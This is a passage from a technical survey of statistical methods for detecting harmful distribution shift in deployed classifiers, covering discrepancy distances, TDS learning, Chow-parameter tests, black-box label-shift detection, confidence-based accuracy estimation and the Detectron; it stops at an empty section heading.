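Ben-David, Gehrke and Kifer (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, argue that total variation is too sensitive for practical use, and give the example of a change in the ninth decimal digit. If numbers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and every number whose ninth decimal digit is 5 is then removed, the probability of the removed set falls from 0.1 to 0, so the total variation is 0.1. Yet no interval's probability changes by more than one billionth.

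Their remedy is to choose in advance a collection A of sets whose probabilities matter, and to look for the largest change among those sets only:

d_A(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets S in A.

If A contains every set, the distance is twice the total variation, and if A contains only the half-lines "at most z", it is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Someone who monitors pollution across a region might choose rectangles or circles on the map. The set whose probability changes most also shows what triggered the alarm. For example, if A contains the intervals of x1, the distance under shift B comes from the band between 0.4 and 0.5, which the engineer with the crude monitor had to know beforehand.

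Ben-David and colleagues also propose a relative version, because a rise in a set's probability from 0 to 0.1 is harder to attribute to chance than a fall from 0.5 to 0.4. It divides the change by the square root of the set's average probability or of one minus that average, whichever is smaller. The rise from 0 to 0.1 then scores 0.45, and the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 scores 0.15. In their experiments, the relative version tended to do better than the plain one.

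Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study the same distance without the factor of 2 and call it the fooling distance. Each of their sets contains the inputs on which some yes-or-no function from a chosen class outputs 1. In one example, the inputs are the medical features of patients with a certain disease, and the question is whether any small decision tree picks out an overrepresented group. A difference that only a huge tree could describe would not yield a simple predictive rule, so the test can ignore it.

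Bun and colleagues show that the formula linking total variation to the accuracy of a classifier two-sample test also holds within a class, where the best function achieves an accuracy of 1/2 plus half the fooling distance. Testers can therefore make a classifier test class-based by restricting the new classifier to the class they care about. Under shift B, the best threshold on x1 reaches an accuracy of 52.8%, while the best interval reaches 55%. Even after choosing thresholds as their model class, the engineers still have to decide which figure matters.

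### From disagreements to errors

The interval is the right choice, because an error is a disagreement between the predictor and the true rule. Two thresholds on x1 disagree on the interval between them, so a detector that is meant to track errors should compare the probabilities of intervals. The discrepancy distance applies this reasoning to any class. It is the largest change in how often two members g and h disagree:

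disc(P, Q) = sup |Pr_Q[g(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr_P[g(x) ≠ h(x)]| over all g and h in the class.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, trace the discrepancy distance to a 2009 paper by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh. For thresholds on x1, shift A scores 0. Shift B scores 0.1, because the band between 0.4 and 0.5 doubles its share. Measuring shift B on half-lines instead would give only 0.056 (0.11 with the factor of 2 in the A-distance), and a change of 5.6 percentage points is too small to account for the 10-point rise in f's error.

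The distance matters because it appears in a bound on the deployment error, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states in a slightly sharper form:

error of f on Q ≤ error of f on P + disc(P, Q) + λ.

Here λ, the best joint error, is the smallest sum of source and deployment error that any single member of the class achieves. For the proof, let g be the member that achieves λ.

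1. On Q, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where f and g disagree. The error of f on Q is therefore at most the error of g on Q plus the disagreement between f and g on Q.
2. The disagreement on Q exceeds the disagreement on P by at most disc(P, Q).
3. On P, f and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement on P is therefore at most the error of f on P plus the error of g on P.

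Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of g sum to λ. In the toy problem with thresholds on x1, the bound is exact under all three shifts.

| Shift | Error of f on P | Discrepancy | Joint error λ | Bound | Actual error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy but not λ, which depends on the deployment labels. A detector based on discrepancy therefore misses shift C.

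The discrepancy can also miss harmful covariate shifts. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4 in the upper half of the square and 0.6 in the lower half. The predictor f is then perfect in the upper half and wrong on 20% of the lower half, so its error is 10% overall. Shift A moves every input into the lower half and doubles the error to 20%. Thresholds on x1 disagree with each other exactly as often as before, so the discrepancy is still 0. The whole rise comes from λ, which is now 10%. A change that the class cannot express does not affect the predictions, but it leaves the errors unchanged only if some member of the class fits the labels well on both P and Q.

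Rich classes have the opposite problem. A class that contains all straight lines includes the rule "predict 1 when x2 exceeds 0.5" and, because a line can miss the square altogether, the rule "predict 1 everywhere". These two rules disagree on half of the source inputs and on every input after shift A, so the discrepancy is 0.5, as large as the total variation. The bound then allows an error of 60%, although the actual error is still 10%. A high discrepancy may therefore mean only that the class contains models nobody would deploy, though a low one is reassuring if λ is small.

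### Comparing the best achievable loss

Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, start from decisions instead of disagreements. Someone must choose one action a for a whole distribution, and ℓ(x, a) is the loss if the input turns out to be x. The lowest average loss that any action achieves under P is

H(P) = inf E_P[ℓ(x, a)] over all actions a.

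The H-divergence measures how much this loss rises when one action has to serve both distributions. (It has little to do with the HΔH-divergence, a relative of the discrepancy distance in work on domain adaptation.) In its simplest form it is

H(½P + ½Q) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)].

If the same action is best for both P and Q, mixing them adds no loss and the divergence is zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is zero only then. The choice of actions and losses therefore determines which changes the divergence detects. In an example about climate change, Zhao and colleagues measure the extra loss from keeping the same energy infrastructure throughout a period instead of adapting it as the climate changes.

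In the toy problem, suppose each x includes its label, the actions are the thresholds on x1, and the loss is the error. Under shift C, the best threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7. The best threshold for each distribution has zero error on it, but no threshold gets below 10% on the mixture, so the divergence is 0.1. Under shift B, the best threshold is 0.5 before and after, so the divergence is zero even though f's error has doubled. In this form, the H-divergence therefore shows whether a newly trained model would need to be different, but not whether the deployed one is failing.

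Without labels, the actions can be probability models of the inputs, and the loss can be the negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly a model fits an input. Two distributions then count as the same if the same model is the best fit for both. The squared MMD is also a special case, in which the action is a point in the kernel's function space, so a test that uses only inputs can also be class-based.

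Estimating the divergence requires care because the best action for a finite sample fits that sample better than it fits the distribution. Given m inputs from each distribution, Zhao and colleagues represent the mixture with m inputs, choosing one from each pair by a coin flip, instead of pooling all 2m. Overfitting then affects all three losses about equally. A permutation test sets the threshold.

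*R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy* (Zhao and Cao, 2023) fits one model to the pooled data and compares its average loss on the two samples. This is simpler but can miss a change. Under shift C, every threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 has the same error on the pooled data, so the fitted model may use 0.6. That threshold has a 10% error on each sample, so the difference is zero.

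### Learners that can refuse a batch

Computing the discrepancy distance means searching over all pairs of models in the class. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that every known algorithm takes exponential time for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary, such as a line in the plane) and decision trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later gave the first proof that the computation is hard in general.

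Klivans and colleagues therefore set a different task, called testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled deployed inputs. It either accepts the deployed inputs and returns a predictor, or rejects them all. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

1. If the learner accepts, the predictor's error on Q is at most ε.
2. If P = Q, the learner accepts.

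This basic version assumes nothing about Q except that one member of the class correctly labels every input in both P and Q. Without that assumption, the first condition allows an error of ε plus a constant multiple of λ, and provably no learner can avoid a term of this size.

When an ordinary two-sample test raises no alarm, that means little, because the test may lack the power to detect the change. In TDS learning, acceptance is the informative result because it comes with a limit on the error. Rejection is good evidence that the inputs have changed, since the learner must accept when P = Q, but it guarantees nothing about the error. The second condition does not require the learner to accept harmless shifts, so a learner may reject shift A, or a much smaller change, and still satisfy the definition.

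One way to build such a learner is moment matching. A moment is the average of a product of features, such as x1, x1x2 or x1²x2. The learner estimates every moment up to degree k on the deployed inputs, and rejects if any is far from its source value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. This works if every function in the class lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close on average under P. Matching moments ensure that the two polynomials stay close under Q.

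Another method suits halfspaces whose boundary the learner can locate to within a small margin. Only the labels of inputs near the boundary then remain uncertain, so the learner checks that few deployed inputs fall there.

With d features, Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels, the algorithm for halfspaces takes time of order d^O(log 1/ε). With noisy labels, the exponent grows to roughly 1/ε², so for ε = 10% the running time is roughly d^100. For some classes, certifying a predictor is much harder than learning one. For example, known algorithms learn convex sets under Gaussian inputs in time exponential in about √d, but any TDS learner for them needs time exponential in d.

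### Discrepancy around one predictor

The discrepancy distance compares all pairs of models, and most pairs have nothing to do with the deployed predictor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore fix f and compare it only with a set N(f) of alternatives, its neighbourhood. The localized discrepancy is

sup (Pr_Q[f(x) ≠ g(x)] − Pr_P[f(x) ≠ g(x)]) over all g in N(f).

Only increases count, because a fall in disagreement cannot raise the predictor's error.

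For shift A and the class of all straight lines, comparing all pairs gave a bound of 60% on the error of f. Requiring one member of each pair to be f limits the largest increase in disagreement to 20 percentage points and lowers the bound to 30%. The worst rival is the rule "predict 1 when x1 + 1.2·x2 exceeds 1.4", whose disagreement with f rises from 37% of source inputs to 57% of inputs after the shift. But this rival cannot be the true rule, because f is wrong on only 10% of source inputs. If N(f) contains only the lines that disagree with f on at most 10% of source inputs, the largest increase is about 6 points and the bound is 16%, compared with an actual error of 10%.

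The bound holds only if the neighbourhood contains the true rule, or the member that achieves λ. A smaller neighbourhood makes the test easier but requires the training algorithm to guarantee a predictor closer to the truth. The new algorithms separate training from testing, so one organisation can train f and another with less computing power can check whether f suits its own inputs.

The largest neighbourhood is the whole class, and for it the test compares Chow parameters. If the outputs of f are coded as +1 and −1, each Chow parameter is the average of f(x) times a product of features, up to a chosen degree. The degree-zero parameter is the average output, and one degree-one parameter is the average of f(x)·x1. The test rejects if any Chow parameter or ordinary moment differs noticeably between P and Q. In the toy problem, the parameters up to degree one are as follows.

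| Average of | Source | After shift A | After shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| f(x)·x1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| f(x)·x2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With enough data, the test rejects both shifts, although shift A is harmless. If the class contained only thresholds on x1, the test could omit every product involving x2 and would then accept shift A. The first row depends only on the outputs of f, and the other rows add information about which inputs produce those outputs.

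A finite list of averages can cover every rival g in the class, even if there are infinitely many. With outputs coded as +1 and −1, the disagreement between f and g is

Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] = ½(1 − E[f(x)g(x)]).

Suppose g lies between a lower polynomial p and an upper polynomial q that are close on average. Then E[f(x)g(x)] differs from E[f(x)q(x)] by at most the average gap between the polynomials. The quantity E[f(x)q(x)] is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, and the average gap is a weighted sum of moments. If these Chow parameters and moments match between P and Q, the disagreement between f and g must be nearly the same under both distributions. The tester doesn't need to find p and q, as long as they exist for every g.

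The number of averages grows quickly with the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, which gives about 4.7 million Chow parameters up to degree two.

Stavropoulos has since improved the guarantee that comes with acceptance. The Chow test limits the error on Q to λ plus the lowest source error in the class, plus a small allowance. If the best member of the class is wrong on 5% of inputs and nothing has shifted, λ is 10% and the guarantee allows an error of 15%. Stavropoulos instead requires that, for every g in the class, the predictor disagrees with g on Q at a rate no higher than g's source error plus a small allowance. Checking this takes only labelled source data and unlabelled deployed inputs. The requirement removes the lowest source error from the limit, which falls to 10% in the example. Stavropoulos also shows that a test of the fooling distance, combined with an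 ordinary learning algorithm, is enough to build a learner with this guarantee.

### Testers that must accept harmless shifts

A detector that is allowed to reject any change is of limited use to engineers who want fewer false alarms. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also built universal testers, which must accept every Q in a broad family, however different it is from P. One is for classifiers that are intersections of several halfspaces and are trained on Gaussian inputs. It must accept any distribution that does not spread too far in any direction (its fourth moments are bounded) and does not concentrate too heavily on any flat slice. This family includes distributions with several peaks and some with heavy tails.

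The tester only checks how many deployed inputs lie far from the centre and how many lie close to the boundary of f. These checks are sufficient because, if f agrees closely with the true rule on Gaussian inputs and the true rule gives each label a reasonable share of those inputs, the two can disagree only far from the centre or near f's boundary. This holds for every input, so f makes no errors elsewhere, whatever Q is. The method of Sethi and Kantardzic, which counts inputs in a classifier's margin, uses a similar intuition but has no such proof. In the toy problem, the count of inputs near the boundary does not respond to shift A but rises under shift B.

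A tester that accepts more shifts is less robust because it relies more on labels it has not seen. For an intersection of k halfspaces, the universal tester keeps its guarantee only if λ is exponentially small in k/ε, while the Chow test tolerates a λ about as large as ε. The geometric argument requires f to be very close to the truth, and even a little label noise or concept shift can violate that condition.

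*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the Chow test in a different way. It gives an example in which exact matching is too strict. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the deployed inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and f outputs 1 for inputs of at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The average output doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the test rejects. But the shift only doubles the weight of inputs that training already covered, so it can at most double f's error.

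Their new condition allows such changes. It requires that every nonnegative polynomial up to some degree have an average over deployed inputs at most R times its average over source inputs, separately for the inputs that f labels 1 and those it labels 0. The error on Q is then at most about R times the sum of λ and the source error. Shifts A and B both meet the condition with R = 2, which gives a limit of 20% for each. The actual error is 10% under shift A and 20% under shift B. They use the condition mainly for PQ learning, in which a learner may abstain on individual inputs, but it also gives TDS learners that must accept whenever the total variation between P and Q is small.

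### How far the proofs reach

The proofs mostly cover halfspaces, decision trees, small logical formulas and similar classes, and usually assume that the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform. Hospital images follow neither distribution, and the networks that classify them are not halfspaces.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that TDS learning with no assumption about the training inputs is as hard as PQ learning, which researchers believe to be intractable even for halfspaces. They avoid this hardness for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees any deployed inputs. That may be possible in a simulation, but a hospital cannot obtain the outcome of an invented patient.

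But researchers have weakened the assumption. The filtering method also works for combinations of a few halfspaces when the training inputs follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian and many other single-peaked distributions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations. The training inputs must be bounded and meet a condition on their tails, but the deployed inputs can follow any distribution. This partly answers the objection, but the networks in current use have many layers.

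The deeper problem with large networks is that their classes are too rich, which better algorithms would not change. If a network can label the available inputs in every possible way, it can separate any source sample from any deployed sample, so the estimated discrepancy is 1 even when P = Q, as it was for total variation. Restricting the comparison to the predictor's own class therefore does not help when that class can express almost every difference.

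Engineers can make the class smaller by fixing the feature extractor and letting only the final layer vary. The two-label classifiers are then halfspaces on the extracted features, and the class has VC dimension at most one more than the number of features. This makes it practical to run a classifier test or compare low-degree Chow parameters on those features. However, the proofs would apply only if the features roughly followed the assumed distribution, and λ could be large after a shift because the extractor may have discarded whatever distinguishes the new inputs from the old.

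## The case for testing the predictor's outputs

A trained predictor f reduces each input to what its task requires. For example, it turns a chest X-ray with millions of pixels into a label or a probability for each label. Engineers can therefore run the source and deployed inputs through f and test whether the two sets of outputs follow the same distribution, without choosing a kernel, an embedding or a comparison class. This works even when a model's supplier discloses only its predictions. It also works for very rich model classes, because the test uses only f, not the other functions its architecture could represent.

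The obvious worry is that the outputs leave out something important. For label shift, they provably do not.

### Black box shift detection

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. It labels about 0.1% of patients positive for months, then 5% in January. Since the classifier has not changed, the distribution of its inputs must have changed. The true rate of pneumonia is probably not 5%, though, because the classifier makes mistakes.

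Their method assumes label shift, so X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same in January as in August, and so do X-rays of patients without it. Since f always gives the same output for the same X-ray, the share of pneumonia patients it labels positive also stays the same. For a prediction ŷ = f(x) and any true label y,

Q(ŷ | y) = P(ŷ | y).

Adding up over the true labels gives the share of deployed inputs that receive prediction i:

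Q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P(ŷ = i | y = j) × Q(y = j).

The probabilities P(ŷ = i | y = j) form the confusion matrix C, which engineers can estimate from held-out source data. The same equation holds for the source distribution, and subtracting one from the other gives

change in output shares = C × change in label proportions.

If C is invertible, the left side is zero only when the label proportions have not changed, so under label shift the output shares change exactly when the label proportions do. Multiplying the output shares in deployment by the inverse of C also recovers the new label proportions without any labels from deployment, provided that every label that occurs in deployment also occurs in the source data.

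Suppose a screening model flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and 10% of source patients are ill. It then flags 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 27% of source patients. If it flags 41% of deployed patients, and π is the share who are ill, then

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41,

so π is 30%. The prevalence has tripled, but the model's error has fallen from 19% to 17%, because it makes fewer mistakes on ill patients than on healthy ones. In this case the engineers can tell from unlabelled data that the shift is benign.

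The predictor need not be accurate. With two labels, C is invertible whenever the model flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. But a poor predictor gives the test less power. At the 5% level, detecting a rise in prevalence from 10% to 20% with 80% power requires about 260 patients with the model above, and about 15,000 with a model that flags 60% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones. Lipton and colleagues likewise found, in an experiment on handwritten digits, that power rose as they trained the classifier for longer.

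If the shift is not a label shift, an alarm is still evidence that the inputs have changed, as with any fixed reduction of the inputs, but the recovered proportions can be badly wrong. In the toy problem, f outputs 1 for every input whose true label is 1 and for 20% of the others, so its positive rate is 0.2 + 0.8π. Shift B raises this rate from 0.600 to 0.644. An engineer who assumed label shift would conclude that the share of true 1s had risen from 50% to 55.6% and that f's error had fallen to 8.9%. In fact, the share has fallen to 44.4% and the error has doubled to 20%.

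Lipton and colleagues suggest checking this by reweighting the source examples to match the estimated proportions, then using a kernel to compare them with the deployed inputs. If a difference remains, such as the surplus of inputs in the band under shift B, label shift is not the whole explanation. Because the check compares inputs, engineers must again choose a kernel.

### How many inputs the toy problem needs

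Shift A leaves the outputs untouched, so a test on them ignores it, as an engineer worried about errors would want.

For shift B, let p₀ = 0.600 be the positive rate on source inputs and p₁ = 0.644 the rate after the shift. If the engineer knows p₀ and tests only for a rise, the number of unlabelled inputs needed for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

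or about 740. (The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to the level and the power.) A test for a change in either direction needs about 940. If the engineer also has to estimate p₀ from a source sample, the one-sided test needs about 1,470 inputs on each side.

The crude monitor needed far fewer because it tracked the share of inputs in the band, which rises by 10 percentage points. The positive rate rises by only 4.4 points, because the other 5.6 move into the band from the region above 0.5, which f also labels 1.

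### Class probabilities and confidence scores

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class, usually with a softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Rabanser and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare how often each label was predicted. They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. The probabilities can reveal a shift that lowers f's confidence without changing its predicted labels.

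Probabilities also help when C is not invertible, which can happen if one class is rare. Suppose a model gives ill patients an average probability of illness of 0.3 and healthy patients 0.1, and never flags anyone. Its labels never change, but its average probability, 0.1 + 0.2π, rises with the prevalence π. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" confusion matrix, which treats each prediction as a random draw from the model's probabilities.

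One can also monitor only the confidence, the probability the predictor assigns to its predicted class, which is a single number however many classes there are. In *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with one class left out, then mixed images of that class into the deployed data. For a neural network on handwritten digits, a share of 1% or 2% was enough for consistent detection. A less accurate logistic regression needed between 2% and 7%, possibly because its confidence was already noisier. But for a network trained on CIFAR-10 without cars, adding cars never triggered an alarm, whatever their share. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have a default class to which they assign unfamiliar inputs with high confidence.

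Confidence can even rise on unfamiliar inputs. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) observed this with unseen digits. A monitor should therefore test for both rises and falls in confidence. To limit false alarms from repeated tests, Ackerman and colleagues compare confidence scores before and after every possible change point and raise the alarm threshold over time.

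Regression models have no class probabilities, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) monitors the uncertainty of their predictions instead. It applies this method to linear models, tree-based models and neural networks.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If the predictor stayed calibrated in deployment, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, and engineers could distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones without labels.

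Neural networks are often overconfident, so researchers first use labelled source data to adjust their confidence scores. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use only a threshold, chosen so that the share of source inputs with confidence below it equals the source error. They then estimate the deployment error as the share of deployed inputs below the same threshold.

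In the toy problem, suppose that f's confidence grows with the distance between x1 and 0.4. The source error is 10%, so the threshold must be set so that 10% of source inputs fall below it. These are the inputs with x1 between 0.35 and 0.45. After shift A, this range still holds 10% of the inputs, and the estimate is correct. After shift B, it holds 14.4%, so the estimate is 14.4%, while the true error is 20%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the engineer would wrongly call shift B benign. After shift C, the estimate is still 10%, and the true error is 30%.

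On most of the image and text datasets that Garg and colleagues tried, the estimates were off by less than 6 percentage points on average. The errors were larger, about 7 to 18 points for the best-performing version, when the deployed images came from subgroups absent from training, such as new breeds within a known category of animal. Garg and colleagues also prove that, in a very simple model with one informative and one misleading feature, the method works if only the misleading feature changes but overestimates accuracy if the range of the informative feature shrinks.

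Newer methods refine the confidence scores. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues calibrate each class separately, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They also combine several confidence scores. This reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods, mainly for shifts in how the images were acquired. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines f's predictions with those of a second model before applying a threshold, so it relies less on f's own confidence.

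None of these refinements addresses a change in the relation between input and label. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may then remain confident in predictions that have become wrong. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, track gradual shifts step by step and request some labels when their estimate becomes too uncertain. The safeguard is sensible, but the method then loses the advantage of working without labels.

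### Confidently wrong predictors

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied how networks that assign images to broad categories perform on new subtypes of those categories. One network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61% on new subtypes, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. For the same loss of accuracy, blurring or otherwise corrupting images reduced confidence by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for new subtypes. Recalibrating the networks on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it.

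A shift can still be detectable from the predictor's outputs even when they lead us to underestimate the damage. Su and colleagues set a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images of familiar subtypes. On three of their datasets, it flagged 12–16% of images of new subtypes. That is too few to identify individual images reliably, but a batch of 100 new images would produce about 14 flags instead of the 5 expected from familiar ones, a difference that a test would usually detect. On a fourth dataset, of plant and animal species, the threshold flagged only 6% of images of new species, so a test based on the number of flags would need roughly 3,000 images.

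Visible damage to the inputs does not always lower confidence enough either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated clouds to satellite images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but a rule that withholds low-confidence predictions still let nearly all predictions through. One alternative method of computing confidence roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

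### Changes that cancel out

Two changes can also offset each other in the outputs. Suppose a new variant of the disease appears in the earlier screening example. Prevalence triples, but the symptoms are different, so the model flags only 43% of ill patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 300 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 130 |
| Healthy and flagged | 180 | 140 |
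| All flagged | 270 | 270 |
| Errors | 190 | 310 |

The model flags 27% of patients both before and after the shift, so no test on its predicted labels can detect the shift, however many patients it covers. A test on the class probabilities might detect it, but only if their distribution changes.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that such cases should be very rare unless an adversary creates them, which is somewhat persuasive here. If the causes of a shift have nothing to do with f, the flagged share would stay at exactly 27% only by coincidence. With more classes, or with full probabilities, more quantities would have to match.

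But a shift can go undetected even if its effects don't cancel exactly. If the toy predictor's positive rate changes by only half a percentage point, the one-sided test needs about 59,000 inputs to detect it, and many systems would make a lot of mistakes before collecting them.

The reply also assumes that the shift is unrelated to what f ignores. This is doubtful, because differences that a network learns to discard in training may matter later. Su and colleagues measured how far each image lay from the familiar categories in their networks' internal features. This measure ranked a new subtype as more unusual than a familiar one 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they started from a network pretrained on a wider set of labels, the figure rose to 75%. The narrower training had hidden the differences between subtypes without any adversary being involved.

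## The case for testing whether equally good models disagree

A test on the outputs of f uses only the deployed model. Other members of the model class usually fit the training data about as well, and a different random seed might have produced one of them instead. If all these models agree on a new input, the training data and the model class together determine the answer, but if some disagree with f, its answer depends partly on chance. Its accuracy on source data is then weak evidence of its accuracy on that input. On this view, a detector should look for equally good models that disagree with f, and raise an alarm when they do so more often on deployed inputs than on source inputs.

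In the toy problem, f has its threshold at 0.4 and an error of 10%. If the class contains only thresholds on x1, every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 does at least as well as f. The threshold at 0.6 disagrees with f most, on the 20% of source inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. This maximum disagreement stays at 20% after shift A and after shift C, which leaves the inputs unchanged. It rises to 29% after shift B, which doubles the share of inputs between 0.4 and 0.5. A detector that tracks the maximum would therefore detect the harmful covariate shift (B), but not the harmless shift (A) or the concept shift (C).

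### PQ learning and Rejectron

The idea grew out of PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Ginsberg and colleagues later adapted for shift detection. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled deployed inputs, and returns a selective classifier, which may abstain on any input. TDS learners, by contrast, accept or reject a whole batch. For any P and Q, provided that some member of the model class labels every input correctly, the classifier must satisfy

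share of source inputs rejected + error on deployed inputs ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Abstentions do not count as errors. A classifier that always abstains makes no errors but rejects every source input, and one that never abstains may make many errors on Q, so neither is good enough.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, takes n training examples and n deployed inputs:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples.
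2. Search the class for the rival that contradicts h on as many of the remaining deployed inputs as possible. Each contradiction on a training input costs more than all n deployed inputs together could earn, so it never pays.
3. If the rival contradicts h on more than a share ε of the deployed inputs, set those inputs aside and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. Predict with h wherever every rival agreed with it, and abstain elsewhere.

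Few errors remain when the algorithm stops. The true rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on every training input, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the deployed inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The search ends quickly because each round sets aside more than a share ε of the inputs. Every rival agrees with h on the whole training set, so if n is large enough for the class, the rivals will seldom disagree with h on new source inputs.

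The classifier should therefore abstain rarely when nothing has changed, so frequent abstention is a sign of shift. But according to Ginsberg and colleagues, Rejectron itself is hard to use because it handles only two classes, assumes a perfect fit to noise-free labels and has no protection against overfitting. It also enforces the penalty in step 2 by repeating every training example n times, so 10,000 examples become about 100 million in each search.

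### How the Detectron trains its rivals

The Detectron replaces the exhaustive search with ordinary training. It trains what Ginsberg and colleagues call constrained disagreement classifiers. Each classifier g comes from the same model class as f and learns from the same data with the same algorithm. It must perform about as well as f on unseen source data and, within those limits, disagree with f on as many deployed inputs as possible.

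With two classes, engineers can train a rival to disagree by flipping f's predicted labels. With N classes there are N − 1 ways to disagree, and the Detectron uses the loss

disagreement loss = −[sum of log g_c(x) over all classes c other than f(x)] / (N − 1),

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. The loss is lowest when g gives no probability to f's answer and divides it equally among the other classes. A more obvious choice would be to maximise the usual cross-entropy loss for f's label, but that quantity has no upper limit, which makes training unstable.

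The total loss adds the usual cross-entropy on the labelled source examples to the disagreement loss on the deployed inputs, with each deployed input weighted by 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of deployed inputs. The weight comes from a counting argument. Suppose a rival gets 1 point for each source example it classifies correctly and 1/(|Q| + 1) points for each deployed input on which it contradicts f. With 50 deployed inputs, it gets 50/51 of a point for contradicting f on all of them, which is less than it gets for one correct source example. Fitting the source data therefore always takes priority over disagreeing with f, as in Rejectron, but without repeating any examples.

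The argument is about counts of right and wrong predictions, however, and training minimises smooth losses, so a rival can trade a little confidence on many source examples for a contradiction on a deployed input. The Detectron therefore checks each rival on held-out source data and stops training if its accuracy falls more than 5 percentage points below f's. In practice, "equally good" means within that margin, so a predictor with 93% accuracy may be compared with rivals at 88%.

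Early stopping matters even more for large neural networks, which can memorise a small batch and disagree with f on all of it whether or not the data has shifted. When Ginsberg and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, the gap between the two disagreement rates was widest after about 50 training steps. With much longer training, both rates approached 100% and the gap vanished. They suggest choosing the number of training steps so that rival models disagree with f on about half of an unshifted batch.

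A single rival may disagree with f in only one way, so the Detectron trains up to five in sequence. Each learns to disagree with f only on inputs where every earlier rival agreed with it. If the first disagrees with f on 20 of 50 inputs, the second on 10 of the remaining 30 and the others on none, the disagreement rate is 30/50, or 60%. In the CIFAR experiment, f and its rivals were more accurate on the inputs where they all still agreed, and this accuracy rose as the sequence grew. This suggests that f misclassified most of the first inputs on which a rival disagreed with it, which is good evidence for a link between disagreement and error, at least on that dataset.

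Decision trees cannot minimise the disagreement loss by gradient descent. For them, the Detectron makes N − 1 copies of each deployed input, gives each copy a different label from those f did not predict, and weights each copy by 1/(N − 1). For a model trained on cross-entropy, this gives exactly the disagreement loss.

A variant of the test replaces the disagreement rate with entropy. For each input, it averages the class probabilities of f and its rivals and computes the entropy of the average. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the entropies on deployed and source inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend this version for its power, although the disagreement rate is easier to interpret.

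### Which shifts count as harmful

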